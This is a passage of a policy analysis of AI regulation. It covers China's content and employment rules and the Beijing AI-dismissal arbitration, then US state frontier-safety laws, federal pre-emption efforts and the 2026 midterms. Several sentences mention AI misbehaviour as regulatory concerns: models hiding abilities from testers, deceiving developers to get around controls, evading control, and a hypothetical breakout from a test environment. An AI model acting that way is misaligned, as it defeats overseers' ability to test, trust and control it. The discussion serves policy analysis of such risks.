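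Others think the rules' purpose matters less than the tools they created. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that if regulators became concerned about frontier risks, they could redirect the registry and self-assessments towards them. Chinese regulators can already require an assessment before a public launch, demand an explanation of a model's training data and algorithms, and suspend a service. TC260 could add a test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons by revising a technical standard, which is much easier than persuading a divided legislature to create a new regulator.

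The exemption for research is the most important of three features that would limit the present system's use for this purpose. Some of the incidents in Framework 3.0 happened during testing, when the model may not yet have been public, so a check before launch would come too late to prevent them. The ethics committees could fill part of this gap, but they belong to the institutions whose projects they review, unless those institutions hire an outside centre.

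Open-weight models are a further difficulty because the authorities can suspend a chatbot but cannot recall a model that people around the world have copied. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users may remove such models' safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy.

Regulators in both China and the United States also lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers is an unsolved research problem, and is much harder than checking whether a chatbot refuses 285 out of 300 questions, which takes time and a good list of questions.

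The two interpretations are compatible. The Party built the system to control content, but the system would also save time if leaders decided to regulate frontier models. Its existence is weak evidence that they will, because officials could keep using it only for censorship.

### Whether fear for stability drove the rules

Sheehan's study of the earlier rules allows a more direct test of whether legitimacy pressure produced them. He describes Chinese policymaking as a funnel with four layers. Events in the economy and society create a need for policy, and leaders interpret those events through Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities. Academics, journalists and companies then argue over what to do, and the bureaucracy writes the rule. He stresses that ideas move back and forth between the layers.

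The push to regulate recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao, a news app whose software chose stories for each reader. This threatened the Party's ability to decide which news people saw and to present a single account of events. Officials worried about this from 2017. The outcry over delivery workers came three years later and only added to a rule the government already wanted.

The rules on synthetic media had a more mixed origin. Face-swap videos caught the public's attention, and regulators began to consider what forged videos could do. Technology companies then persuaded regulators to replace the alarming word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis". Ideas also came from foreign debates throughout, including one about algorithmic transparency in New York City, so domestic pressure was never the only source.

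Fear for stability therefore explains fairly well why China regulated early and what it chose to ban, but it explains less about how strict the rules became. In 2023 the Party had as much reason as ever to worry about what chatbots might tell people, yet it relaxed much of the draft because it also wanted Chinese companies to catch up. It kept the part that mattered most to its hold on power, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict.

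Sheehan works backwards from finished rules, so he finds the complaints that changed something and misses those that officials ignored or censored. The delivery workers' success therefore does not show how often public anger shapes Chinese AI rules. Measures on employment and the halt to new robotaxi permits are further cases.

Concern about frontier risks seems to have reached the government through experts and industry rather than the public. There is little sign that the Chinese public demanded protection from rogue AI, and the incidents in Framework 3.0 come from reports within the industry. Chinese experts have discussed such risks for years, and in July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies AI risk, quotes his call for laws, technological monitoring, early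 warning and emergency response. Framework 3.0 repeated that list two months later, which fits Sheehan's account of how Xi's guidance becomes policy.

This concern may still be related to the Party's security. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, so leaders who believed the danger was real would have a reason to prevent it even if no citizen complained.

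It is unclear how widely Chinese officials share that belief. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In early 2026 Sheehan asked roughly a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank a list of risks that included catastrophe. They ranked misinformation and job losses almost equally at the top, far ahead of the other risks.

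## China's policy on jobs lost to AI

Chinese policy advisers began to worry about jobs only recently. In Sheehan's early 2024 exercise, participants ranked employment sixth out of seven risks. By early 2026 it had risen to second. He calls the exercise unscientific, and with only about 12 participants, replacing a few of them could have changed the result. But government documents also put more emphasis on employment over those two years, even as the government tried to spread AI through the economy as fast as it could.

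### Adoption targets and unemployment

The State Council (2025) launched the "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 to bring AI into six fields, including industry, consumption and public governance. The plan's best-known targets are a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030 for "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents", meaning devices with AI built in and software that carries out tasks. The targets do not cover the share of companies that use AI or the share of work that AI does.

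It is unclear how officials will measure progress toward the 2027 target. USSC, an Australian research centre, found no guidance on this. Geopolitechs takes the target to mean that more than 70 percent of people will use AI products. On that reading, China could get most of the way to the target by selling new phones, without replacing any workers.

Official adoption figures also vary widely. Xinhua reported a rate of over 80 percent in key industries for October 2026. But according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), just over 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI at the end of 2025. Some of the difference may be real growth, but the two figures probably measure different things.

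The government also has to keep people in work. Average urban unemployment was not alarming in 2025, at 5.2 percent (Li, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*), but youth unemployment is much higher. Scanlon puts it at 18.9 percent in August 2025, after a surge of new graduates, and 16.9 percent in March 2026. These rates are not comparable with the 21.3 percent of June 2023, because the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure after that peak and months later introduced a new measure that excludes students (Stephen G., *China on AI Job Loss*).

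Nobody knows how much of this unemployment AI has caused. Scanlon also mentions weak private hiring and the property crisis, both of which began before companies had much AI to deploy. A government worried about its legitimacy may care less about the actual cause than about what people believe the cause is. Sheehan thinks the Party now worries about public fear of AI as well as job losses.

Many officials do not accept that the two goals conflict. Experts affiliated with the labour ministry expect AI to create at least as many jobs as it destroys, though with a delay, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. China's output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and most people whose work disappeared in those decades ended up better off. Sheehan suspects that leaders expected AI to follow the same pattern. Their confidence weakened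 when wages and hiring failed to recover after the Covid lockdowns.

### From concern to policy

Several advisers told Sheehan that the turning point came in the summer of 2024, when taxi drivers in Wuhan complained about robotaxis. TC260's safety frameworks reflect the change. The first, published that year, described AI as "transforming traditional views on employment". The second, published in September 2025, predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour.

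The AI Plus plan called for *employment risk assessments*, which estimate how an AI application would affect jobs. A couple of months later, a standards group finalised a voluntary national standard with general guidance on assessing generative AI applications. Hunan province included employment risk assessments in its own AI plan in October 2025. But in November, a researcher at a think tank under the National Development and Reform Commission admitted in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, that China's systems for monitoring such risks were still weak and that its laws had fallen behind.

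On 27 January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised an official document on AI and employment, as reported in Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). The 15th Five-Year Plan, which followed in March, promised to "comprehensively address" how new technologies such as AI and changes abroad affect employment. The passage is only two sentences long in Sheehan's translation, though.

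In June the State Council issued a five-year employment plan. The plan's Chinese text makes avoiding the risk of mass unemployment its "bottom line", a phrase Chinese officials use for an outcome they must not allow. The plan also gives priority to stable employment in labour-intensive industries, according to Huang in *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*.

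The document the ministry had promised came out on 23 October, nearly nine months after the announcement. The General Office of the State Council issued it to every province and ministry, so it carries more weight than a notice from the labour ministry alone.

### What the October guidelines require

The guidelines tell officials to introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and to be cautious about how widely and quickly it spreads in labour-intensive industries. They also encourage companies to try out a "buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work.

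The guidelines make the requirements for employment risk assessments somewhat firmer. If an AI project needs market-access approval and might cause large job losses, officials have to assess its effect on employment as part of the review. Robotaxis would probably need this assessment, because their operators need permits. For other projects, officials are to carry out assessments as circumstances allow. When an assessment predicts heavy losses, officials are to arrange support for the workers, but the guidelines contain no instruction to reject the project.

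The guidelines also add job losses from AI to the government's contingency planning for mass unemployment and call for shared data and early warnings. They set no deadlines, numerical limits or new penalties.

Delegates and officials had suggested stronger measures at the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main advisory body, in 2025. Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFlytek, proposed a special insurance scheme and a delay before layoffs. Lü Guoquan of the official trade union federation pointed to foreign practices that China could copy, including limits on replacing workers. Stephen G. describes both sets of ideas, and the guidelines adopted the mildest form of each or left it out:

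| Subject | Idea raised in 2025 | October 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before layoffs | 6 to 12 months | Companies encouraged to try a buffer period of unspecified length |
| Insurance | A special scheme for jobs lost to AI | Existing unemployment benefits, paid on time and in full |
| Limit on replacement | No more than 30 percent of workers in one position | None |
| Tax to fund benefits | An extra 0.5 to 3 percent | None |
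| Monitoring | Heavy users of AI must report the jobs it replaces | Government departments share data and build monitoring models |

The omissions suggest that the government wants companies to soften the effects of automation but does not want to make automation much more expensive. Some of its experts would go further. Yicai Global quotes Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, who suggests regulating job displacement that brings no corresponding benefit to society. Such a rule would require officials to judge which automation is worthwhile, and the guidelines include no such judgment.

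### The Beijing dismissal case

Chinese labour law already gives some protection to employees replaced by AI. The Labor Contract Law lets an employer end a contract after a "material change" in the objective circumstances on which it was based. A technology company in Beijing relied on this rule when it dismissed an employee named Liu after automating the job, arguing that the arrival of AI was such a change.

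The arbitrator disagreed. A material change has to be unforeseeable and outside the parties' control, like a natural disaster or a change in government policy. The company had chosen to adopt AI for business reasons, so it could not pass the risks of that choice on to Liu. The dismissal was unlawful, and the company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). The Beijing authorities added that employers in this position should first consider changing the contract, retraining the employee or finding them another post.

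This reasoning could apply to almost any new technology, since companies almost always adopt technology deliberately. A company can still automate the work, but it can't use automation as a legal justification for dismissing the person who did it.

Commentators disagree about how far the decision binds anyone else. Beijing's labour bureau published it as a model case, which Scanlon compares to *stare decisis*, the American rule that courts follow earlier decisions. The comparison is probably too strong. Scanlon calls the decision a court ruling, but Sheehan and Stephen G. both describe an arbitration. A Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that the case would serve as a reference in the city and might influence arbitrators in other provinces, especially in the north. A Xinhua commentary supporting the reasoning suggests some approval at higher levels, though Sheehan notes that this does not settle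 national policy.

Employers can also get around the decision by leaving posts empty when people resign, using short contracts or hiring through agencies. Many commenters on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, argued that companies risk little, because few employees go through arbitration and those who win may get only the severance they were owed. They also feared that a record of arbitration would make it harder to find another job. But a friend of Sheehan's told him that workers often bring such cases and win.

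Two large groups, unemployed graduates and gig workers, would gain little even from strict enforcement. A company that uses AI instead of hiring graduates has not dismissed anyone, and if dismissal becomes expensive, some employers may hire even fewer of them. Many of China's roughly 200 million gig workers have no clear employment relationship with the platforms they work for. Drivers and couriers are among the people most likely to protest together, so the government would need other measures to keep them calm.

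### Whether fear of unrest will slow adoption

Scanlon argues that Beijing's commitment to stable employment will increasingly interfere with its plans for AI. Field experiments have shown that local officials respond to threats of collective action, and these officials can see which workers a new technology threatens. She cites the Beijing case and the pause in new robotaxi approvals after the Wuhan complaint as early signs. An industry representative also told her in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of autonomous delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's couriers. She infers that China may be less capable of disruptive AI adoption than many in Washington assume, although she says it "remains to be seen" whether adoption will slow.

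The October guidelines, published five months after her article, support part of this argument because they call for caution in labour-intensive industries. But they also tell officials to deepen AI Plus, make AI cheaper for small businesses and use state investment funds to support AI companies. Two days before their release, the general offices of the Party and the State Council called for the full implementation of AI Plus, according to a headline in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. Local targets have not been relaxed either. In July, the city of Chongqing repeated the goal of more than 90 percent by 2030 in its own plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*.

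The unchanged targets are weaker evidence against Scanlon than they seem, because they count devices and agents. A city could reach the 90 percent target while keeping robots out of its warehouses. Officials therefore seem most likely to delay the uses of AI that threaten large and visible groups of workers and promote the rest, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would suggest.

Automation in labour-intensive industries could be slow for commercial reasons, even if officials did nothing to slow it. Chinese labour is still fairly cheap, which reduces the incentive to replace it. One clothing manufacturer left an automated production line idle because it cost too much to start up and experienced workers made better clothes. To show that officials had slowed automation, researchers would need to find profitable projects that officials delayed or changed after an employment assessment. The government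 published the guidelines only in late October 2026, so there has been little time for such cases to appear.

The government could also respond to discontent without slowing AI, most obviously by compensating people who lose their jobs, as it has done for coal workers. Between 2016 and 2020, the central government committed 100 billion yuan to support an estimated 1.3 million displaced workers, or about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. In the mining city of Wuhai, this support helped prevent unrest. At the same rate, helping 10 million people displaced by AI would cost the central government 770 billion yuan. Local governments are now deep in debt, and some have fallen behind on their own employees' wages.

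Xi Jinping also objects to generous welfare in principle. In a 2021 speech he warned against "welfarism", which he thinks encourages idleness. An income safety net was popular with Chinese respondents in Edelman's poll, but it is the kind of policy Xi distrusts. The idea is at least open to discussion, since Cai Fang, a prominent labour economist, has suggested that China explore a universal basic income.

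Reassuring the public costs much less. State media have published commentaries arguing that AI will not take people's livelihoods, and *Science and Technology Daily* told online platforms to stop spreading the message that anyone who doesn't use AI will be left behind. The October guidelines also include a request that officials guide public opinion. These messages might calm people for a while, but they are unlikely to reassure someone who has just lost a job.

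Compensation is expensive and reassurance has limits, so making layoffs harder is an attractive way to gain time. Sheehan interprets the Beijing case this way. He doubts that companies under strong competitive pressure could keep paying workers they no longer need, but he thinks China's dominance of many supply chains might give its manufacturers more room to do so.

Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, is less confident that the government can control the timing. He argues that the faster AI spreads, the sooner its social harms will arrive, possibly faster than even an adaptable authoritarian state can manage. His main example is a student who starts a degree at 18 and may find at 22 that the field has changed completely, without any local official having approved a project that caused the change. Officials who fear unrest can slow the spread of robotaxis, which need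 permits, but they have much less influence over thousands of offices that each decide to hire one fewer junior accountant.

### Effects on dangerous models

None of these measures would directly limit a dangerous model. An employment risk assessment considers what an application would do to jobs, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would pass if it replaced no workers. The measures also apply when companies put AI to use, but a model may become dangerous earlier, during training or testing. A laboratory that automated its own research with AI might increase the risk of losing control of its systems, but would displace at most a few well-paid engineers.

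The measures could still affect safety indirectly. Slower deployment would leave fewer places where a faulty system could cause harm, and might leave developers less revenue to spend on more powerful models. But these effects are probably small, because the guidelines slow only some uses and promote many others. They also favour AI in hazardous workplaces, where it can keep people out of danger but its mistakes could be especially harmful.

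Officials who already review a project's effect on jobs could add questions about severe harm, and some of the expertise they would need is already available. Singer reports that the experts TC260 convened to study falling demand for labour also considered terrorism and biological weapons. But a review of applications, like the chatbot rules, would miss internal models and open-weight copies abroad.

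## AI bills in the US states and federal attempts to override them

The United States has no national rules on generative AI like China's. Congress has passed only narrow measures, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. Most other binding AI rules come from the states. State legislators must win elections, so their laws are good evidence of which public worries about AI become constraints.

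### How many laws the states have passed

Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 159 state AI laws in 2025 and 109 in 2026 up to July 1. Brennen directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, which counts data centre laws separately.

| | 2025, up to July 1 | 2025, full year | 2026, up to July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 159 | 109 |
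| Data centre laws | 27 | 37 | 28 |
| States with a new AI law | 39 | 46 | 29 |

The 2026 total has grown since July. Illinois enacted a law on frontier models on July 6, and California enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas (AI imitations of real people), as Jones reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (2026). States enacted about three quarters of the 2025 laws in the first half of the year. If 2026 followed the same pattern, its total would be about 143.

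Fewer states have passed AI laws in 2026, partly because of when legislatures meet. Texas, Montana and two other states hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session on July 1.

Most of these laws probably put little pressure on AI developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers only bills likely to create direct duties for private companies, which excludes most changes to criminal law and rules on elections or schools. Of the 210 such bills it tracked in 2025, 20 had passed their legislatures at the time of the count, and some of those still awaited action by the governors of California and New York.

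### Which constraints pass in both parties' states

Both Democratic-led and Republican-led states passed most types of constraint in 2026. A party leads a state here if it holds the governorship and both legislative chambers.

| Type of constraint | Main subjects of new state laws in 2026 | States that passed them |
|---|---|---|
| Content rule | Fake intimate images | Led by either party |
| User-protection rule | Companion chatbots, AI in health insurance, pricing algorithms | Led by either party |
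| Disruption limit | Electricity costs, water use and tax breaks of data centres | Led by either party |
| Frontier safety rule | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Led by Democrats only |

The fifth type, international commitments, is missing because the Constitution bars states from making treaties.

State lawmaking changed fastest on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. In 2025, only California and New York, both led by Democrats, passed laws on them. In the first half of 2026, eight states led by Republicans and six led by Democrats did so. Most of the new laws build on the first two, requiring operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to deal with talk of self-harm and with sexual content involving minors. Bills with Republican support are more likely to include strict age checks and parental supervision.

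Some of these laws are severe. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* describes a law in Republican Tennessee that makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. Engine, which lobbies for startups, may be reading the law broadly. Democratic Oregon lets individuals sue chatbot companies.

China also banned virtual partners for minors in 2026, so governments with very different sources of legitimacy have singled out the same product and the same group of users.

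The parties have also converged on data centres. For 15 years, state laws on them did little except offer tax breaks. In 2026 Oklahoma required electricity companies to set special rates so that very large customers pay the costs they cause. Alabama gave its utility regulator the power to review large electricity contracts, and Idaho limited where data centres can get water for cooling. All three are Republican states. Democratic-led Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment.

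Some local governments have gone much further. Dozens of cities have paused data centre construction, and a handful have banned it permanently. Only two state legislatures have passed a moratorium. Maine's governor vetoed the first, although the state did exclude data centres from a tax exemption for business equipment. New York's bill was awaiting a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul in early July 2026. The difference between cities and states makes sense if politicians respond to their voters, because residents near a site bear the noise and the strain on the grid, while the investment and much of the tax revenue benefit the whole state.

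There has been surprisingly little legislation on AI and jobs, given how many Americans expect AI to reduce employment. California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses Act" that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), and in mid-September the bill still needed Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. It would restrict how employers decide on dismissals but wouldn't stop them from replacing workers with AI. China's October guidelines address replacement more directly, though they are not binding on companies.

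### Colorado's retreat

Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination have almost disappeared from state politics. The model for them was Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, which covered systems that help make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or lending. It would have required companies to run risk management programmes, assess each system's impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

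Colorado's AI law never took effect. Legislators delayed it, then opponents challenged it in federal court with the Justice Department's support, and a court paused enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people and disclose information. It takes effect in January 2027, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

Federal opponents kept citing the old law after its repeal. In July 2026, a Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws named it, as Sequeira reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

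### Safety laws for frontier models

California first tried to pass a strict frontier AI law, SB 1047, introduced by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The bill put duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors. It also required a "kill switch", the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), he thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk.

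Newsom then appointed a group of experts, and Wiener based a milder bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, while smaller ones must publish a basic report on each model and notify the state of serious incidents.

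SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
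- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers have to publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it and review it every year. When they release a model, they publish a summary of their risk assessments. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

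SB 53 is stricter on severe harm than anything binding in China, but it doesn't say how safe a model has to be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" because developers only explain whether and how they manage the risks.

The same analysis lists what legislators gave up "to address opposition concerns". An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, covered companies with revenue above $100 million and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million and made the assessments of internal models confidential.

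New York's law had a similar history. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to be nearly identical to California's law (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*). The legislature did so in 2026.

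Illinois was the first state to go beyond the California model. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, has the same thresholds as California's law but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

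| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

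Where an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, California and Illinois both require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours.

The audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is adequate. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out that a company could do everything it promised and still release a dangerous model (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The penalty for breaking a plan may encourage companies to promise less, though a visibly weak plan could hurt their reputation.

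The definition of an incident leaves another gap. In California and Illinois, developers have to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. They also have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. If a model broke out of a test environment and attacked a company's computers, its developer might not have to report it under either rule.

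The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also become outdated, since a dangerous model that needed less computing power would fall outside all three laws. A California state agency must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

No other state had passed a comparable law by late October 2026, when *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, listed the same three. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection. Republicans have shown some interest in such laws. A Republican legislator in Michigan introduced a bill with independent audits, and bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah combined rules on catastrophic risk with plans to protect children. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

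The state laws could make some international commitments easier for the US government to accept. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills with the European Union's rules for general-purpose models and the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. All of them include a safety plan, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks and some form of publication. A treaty with these four requirements would require little of the largest American companies beyond what state law already does. It would therefore add little safety in the United States, and its main value to the US government would be that it binds developers in other countries.

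### The federal campaign against state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but failed because members of both parties objected.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump instead signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order targeted laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic laws and explore withholding federal broadband money from the states that had them. Trump argued that a clutter of state rules was too risky in a race with China, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California was the most exposed because it had enacted more AI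 regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

The order named some types of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including rules on child safety and data centre infrastructure. The White House also said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to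 Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Prominent members of both parties attacked the draft. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws.

The administration has been cautious in court too. ABC News reported in mid-June that the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state over its AI law or withhold money. It had supported other people's lawsuits, as in Colorado. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department also backed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which creates fake nude images of people. Many people would consider that ban consumer protection, so the exemptions may protect states less than they seemed to.

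Opponents of state laws have a constitutional argument that does not depend on the order. Courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as barring states from placing excessive burdens on interstate trade, even when Congress has not acted. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) apply this rule to AI in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written on behalf of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argue that many state AI bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders that greatly outweigh the local benefits.

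The argument is probably weakest against the laws on frontier AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that much of SB 53 puts into law what the major companies already claim to do, which would make the extra burden small. A federal court has also declined a major developer's request to block a separate California law on disclosing training data.

States can act against AI companies without new AI laws. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under existing laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Federal pre-emption of state laws on model development might not block such lawsuits.

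The administration has opposed state laws while also restraining AI itself. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release. Its June order made this review voluntary, but in the same month the White House barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. In November the Justice Department set up a second task force, this one to coordinate enforcement against AI misuse, as Dille reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

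These measures followed a demonstration of what a model could do to computer security, and there is little sign that voters had asked for them. They suggest that an American government can accept some constraints on frontier AI without public pressure, at least when the danger looks like a threat to national security and the federal government keeps control.

Some states would accept a federal standard if it were strict enough. Illinois lets developers comply with its law by following a federal one if the federal rules on audits and incident reports are at least equivalent to its own. Until such a federal standard exists, the three states with frontier AI laws may set the standard for the country. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, and companies are unlikely to write separate safety plans for different states.

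### Why some bills pass and others fail

Voter concern explains the subjects of the bills fairly well. Chatbot bills multiplied after lawsuits and widely reported cases in which chatbots had allegedly encouraged young people to consider suicide. Data centres affect electricity bills, and the cost of living was a major concern for midterm voters. Both worries are concrete and shared by voters across parties.

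But concern does not explain which bills succeed within a state. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills in five states, lists seven consumer protection bills in Illinois, all of which failed. One would have required companies to tell customers when they were talking to a machine, and another would have added safeguards to companion chatbots. The same legislature passed its frontier law with only five votes against, all from Republican senators. Many voters have been frustrated by automated customer service, but probably few have ever thought about audits of models trained with 10²⁶ operations.

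Industry lobbying explains this contrast better. The frontier law affects a few very large companies, two of which, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported it. A rule on customer service would affect businesses in every legislator's district. OpenAI had opposed similar bills before, but it told Illinois senators that aligned laws in a few large states could help create a national direction. A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer that states pass matching laws.

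Lobbying also helps explain how strict the laws are. California removed its audit requirement after industry objections, and New York did the same after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". CSIS finds that the strictest frontier AI bills failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. But industry does not always win. Illinois's audit requirement passed even though TechNet, an association of technology executives, complained that it asked auditors for subjective judgments without any national standards. Tennessee's felony provision is also not what one would expect from industry lobbying.

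State legislators copy much of the wording of their AI bills from other states, because adapting a law takes less work than writing one and companies prefer rules that match. But they still choose which laws to copy. California and New York passed both chatbot laws and frontier AI laws in 2025. Republican-led states copied the chatbot laws but not the frontier laws, so having a law to copy cannot by itself explain the difference.

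The exemptions in Trump's order could be the reason, because they covered child safety but not frontier models. Republican legislators could therefore regulate chatbots without defying him. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced which laws states passed. This comparison supports his view but is not conclusive, because parents also worry more about chatbots than about frontier models.

Other evidence suggests that the order had a modest effect. States passed almost as many data centre laws in the first half of 2025, before the exemption existed, as in the first half of 2026. The laws shifted from tax breaks to restrictions, but rising electricity costs alone could explain that. The retreat from rules on algorithmic discrimination also began before the order, when Virginia's governor vetoed a bill in 2025 and Colorado delayed its law.

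The threat to broadband money also had little visible effect. By July 2026, 61 percent of Republican-led states and 69 percent of Democratic-led states had passed an AI law that year. States that had passed one stood to receive an average of $742 million each from the federal programme, compared with $921 million for states that had not. States with more to lose may have held back, but California, which has a large allocation, has since passed several AI laws, and counting it among the states that have passed one narrows the gap.

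Republican votes for the Illinois law are weaker evidence of defiance than they appear, because Democrats had enough votes to pass it alone. A Republican could therefore please worried voters without changing the outcome. A frontier AI law in a Republican-controlled state would be a better test. Michigan's bill shows that at least one Republican legislator was willing to propose such legislation.

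Governors of both parties have done much of the softening of state AI bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and, in 2025, a bill to keep children away from potentially harmful companion chatbots. Hochul insisted on a milder RAISE Act, and the governors of Maine and Virginia also vetoed bills their legislatures had passed. Elections can push legislators and governors in different directions. A legislator can win credit in one district for standing up to technology companies, while a governor answers to the whole state and is more likely to be blamed if investment goes elsewhere.

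## AI in the 2026 US elections and in Congress

When governors and legislators decide how strict an AI law should be, they are partly guessing how voters will react. The elections of November 3, 2026 tested some of those guesses. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that many of them had campaigned against data centres. But voters had many reasons to be unhappy with President Trump's party, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate.

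### Money for and against regulation

Most of the AI money came from two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

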